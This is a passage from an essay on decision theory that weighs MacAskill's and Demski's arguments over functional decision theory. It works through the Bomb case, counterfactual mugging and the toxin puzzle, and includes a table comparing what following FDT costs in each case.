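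MacAskill finds several measures of success in the FDT paper, including utility over repeated trials, utility in practice, utility in fair problems and utility in worlds other than the agent's own. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly mean that an agent who runs FDT will do best over her life. That makes FDT a decision procedure, whereas CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who wants to win also needs advice such as not bringing the queen out too early. On this view, FDT and CDT aren't really rivals, and the best procedure for a human being is a collection of rough rules that resembles neither. The best procedure also depends on the world. If MacAskill's child were about to face boxes filled by a long-dead predictor, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT if he didn't know what was in them, but CDT if he knew and she didn't.

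He proposes to keep CDT and apply it to everything, including acts, characters and rules. One can then say that the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, or who pays the driver, even though the act of paying is wrong. In the toxin puzzle, this implies that before midnight the agent should become someone who will drink, but that she shouldn't drink when the afternoon comes. This is coherent, but it doesn't help her form the intention if she believes it and plans to act rightly.

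The approach helps less in counterfactual mugging. As *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* points out, someone who has learnt that a deterministic coin landed tails knows that the prize was never available. If she updates on this before evaluating her dispositions, being disposed to pay looks as bad to her as paying.

Demski offered MacAskill a more exact standard, under which an act is best if it belongs to the policy with the highest expected utility according to the probabilities that define the problem. If the problem is drawn as a one-player game tree, FDT picks the plan with the highest average utility from the root, while CDT also requires the plan to be best from every later point. MacAskill replied with the example of someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Judged by her earlier probabilities,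 he said, she should eat avocado, which he considered absurd.

That misunderstands the standard. Suppose she originally thought there was a 60% chance that she would prefer avocado, and that eating the one she prefers is worth 1 and eating the other is worth 0. Always eating avocado is then worth 0.6, while tasting both and eating the one she prefers is worth 1. So by her earlier probabilities, she should eat hummus now. Choosing by those probabilities conflicts with choosing by her current knowledge only when something else, such as a prediction, depends on what she would do after a different observation or makes her present observation depend on her choice.

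Demski's standard is clear, and FDT does well by it in simple cases. But a critic can accept that and still ask why it is the right standard for someone who knows more than those probabilities reflect. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, part of an earlier forum debate, gives the critics' position that nobody denies one-boxers are better off on average, but a decision theory should say what is rational, not what kind of agent to be. Demski thinks distinguishing between acts, policies and procedures doesn't block his argument, because a good procedure should follow good policies, and good policies should prescribe good acts. The central disagreement is whether an act is good because a good policy prescribes it.

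### Someone who is already in the unlucky branch

Defenders of FDT often reply that its followers almost never end up in these situations. Demski compares blaming Fiona for the bomb to blaming a gambler who took an excellent bet and lost. Another commenter compares it to calling airline passengers fools because their plane crashed.

These comparisons leave out the choice that makes Fiona's case difficult. The gambler has already lost and the passengers can't get off the plane, but Fiona can still take Right and live. A closer comparison would be a passenger who declines to buy a parachute for $100 as the plane goes down. Even this comparison unfairly favors her critics, because a willingness to take Right makes the predictor plant bombs, while a willingness to buy parachutes doesn't make planes crash.

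That difference is a good reason to have the policy, but it isn't obviously a reason to follow it once the bomb is there. The unlikelihood of her situation can't be a reason either, since she is already in it. One commenter on MacAskill's critique notes that a selfish person would gladly have bound herself to take Left before she looked. Another imagines her replying that she didn't bind herself, so it is now rational to take Right. That commenter admits to not knowing how to answer her unless such selfish values are somehow mistaken.

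A real person in this position should doubt the story. If a bomb would cost her the equivalent of $10 million, Left is the better policy only if the chance that it contains a bomb, even though she would take it, is below one in 100,000. That includes the chance that the note is a fraud, or that somebody plants bombs without predicting anything. Hardly anyone could rule these out so confidently. A sensible follower of FDT would therefore take Right in almost any real version of Bomb. But MacAskill can stipulate that she is certain of the set-up, and then FDT requires her to take Left.

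*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* takes the unlucky agent's position more seriously than most defences of FDT do. It suggests treating FDT's advice as a theory of which commitments to make and leaving the word "rational" to other theories. A person resolves now to act in every future situation as she would have wanted to bind herself to act. When she later sees the bomb in Left, she curses Omega, weeps and reaches for the other box, but she finds that she can't betray her past self and takes Left out of something like loyalty.

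This makes her behaviour easier to imagine and gives people who have made the resolution a motive that critics can recognise. But it concedes much of what the critics wanted, since the act no longer has to be rational when she performs it. It also does not help someone who never made the resolution. Nesov's agent may be such a person, because she learns of the game only after the toss. Kavka's agent still has until midnight to make the resolution, although she knows she readily releases herself from promises to herself.

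The cases differ in how often a follower of FDT has to bear the cost, and in whether she has anything to show for it:

| Case | Cost of following FDT at that point | How often its followers face it | What they have gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Her life, to save $100 | Once in a trillion trillion times | Nothing |
| Mechanical blackmail | $999,000 | 9 times in 10,000 | Nothing |
| Counterfactual mugging | $100 | Half the time | Nothing |
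| Toxin puzzle with an accurate scanner | $10,000 | Nearly always | $1,000,000 |
| The sleepers | A leg | 99.9% of the time | Thirty years awake |

The reply that these situations almost never arise fails in both puzzles, because half of all Fionas who play Omega's game lose $100 and nearly all who accept the billionaire's offer have to drink the toxin.

The principle of guaranteed payoffs counts against both paying the mugger and drinking the toxin. So does Schwarz's remark about what is on the table, because by the afternoon the agent can no longer lose the million. Anyone who rejects FDT on these grounds should also accept that the hitchhiker may keep her $1,000 after her rescue. The complaint that the agent suffers for nothing is narrower. It applies to Bomb, blackmail and the mugging, but someone who drinks the toxin is $990,000 better off than if she had been unwilling to drink it.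 Gauthier's later rule separates the cases in the same way, so it also implies that the agent should pay the blackmailer and take Right in Bomb.

Paying Omega while taking Right in Bomb is harder to justify. The tiny chance of meeting the bomb makes the policy of taking Left more attractive, so it can't be the reason for taking Right. If no sum of money is worth any risk of burning to death, then *D* has no upper limit and FDT itself recommends Right. But a person who valued her life that way would also have to refuse to drive a mile to collect $100.
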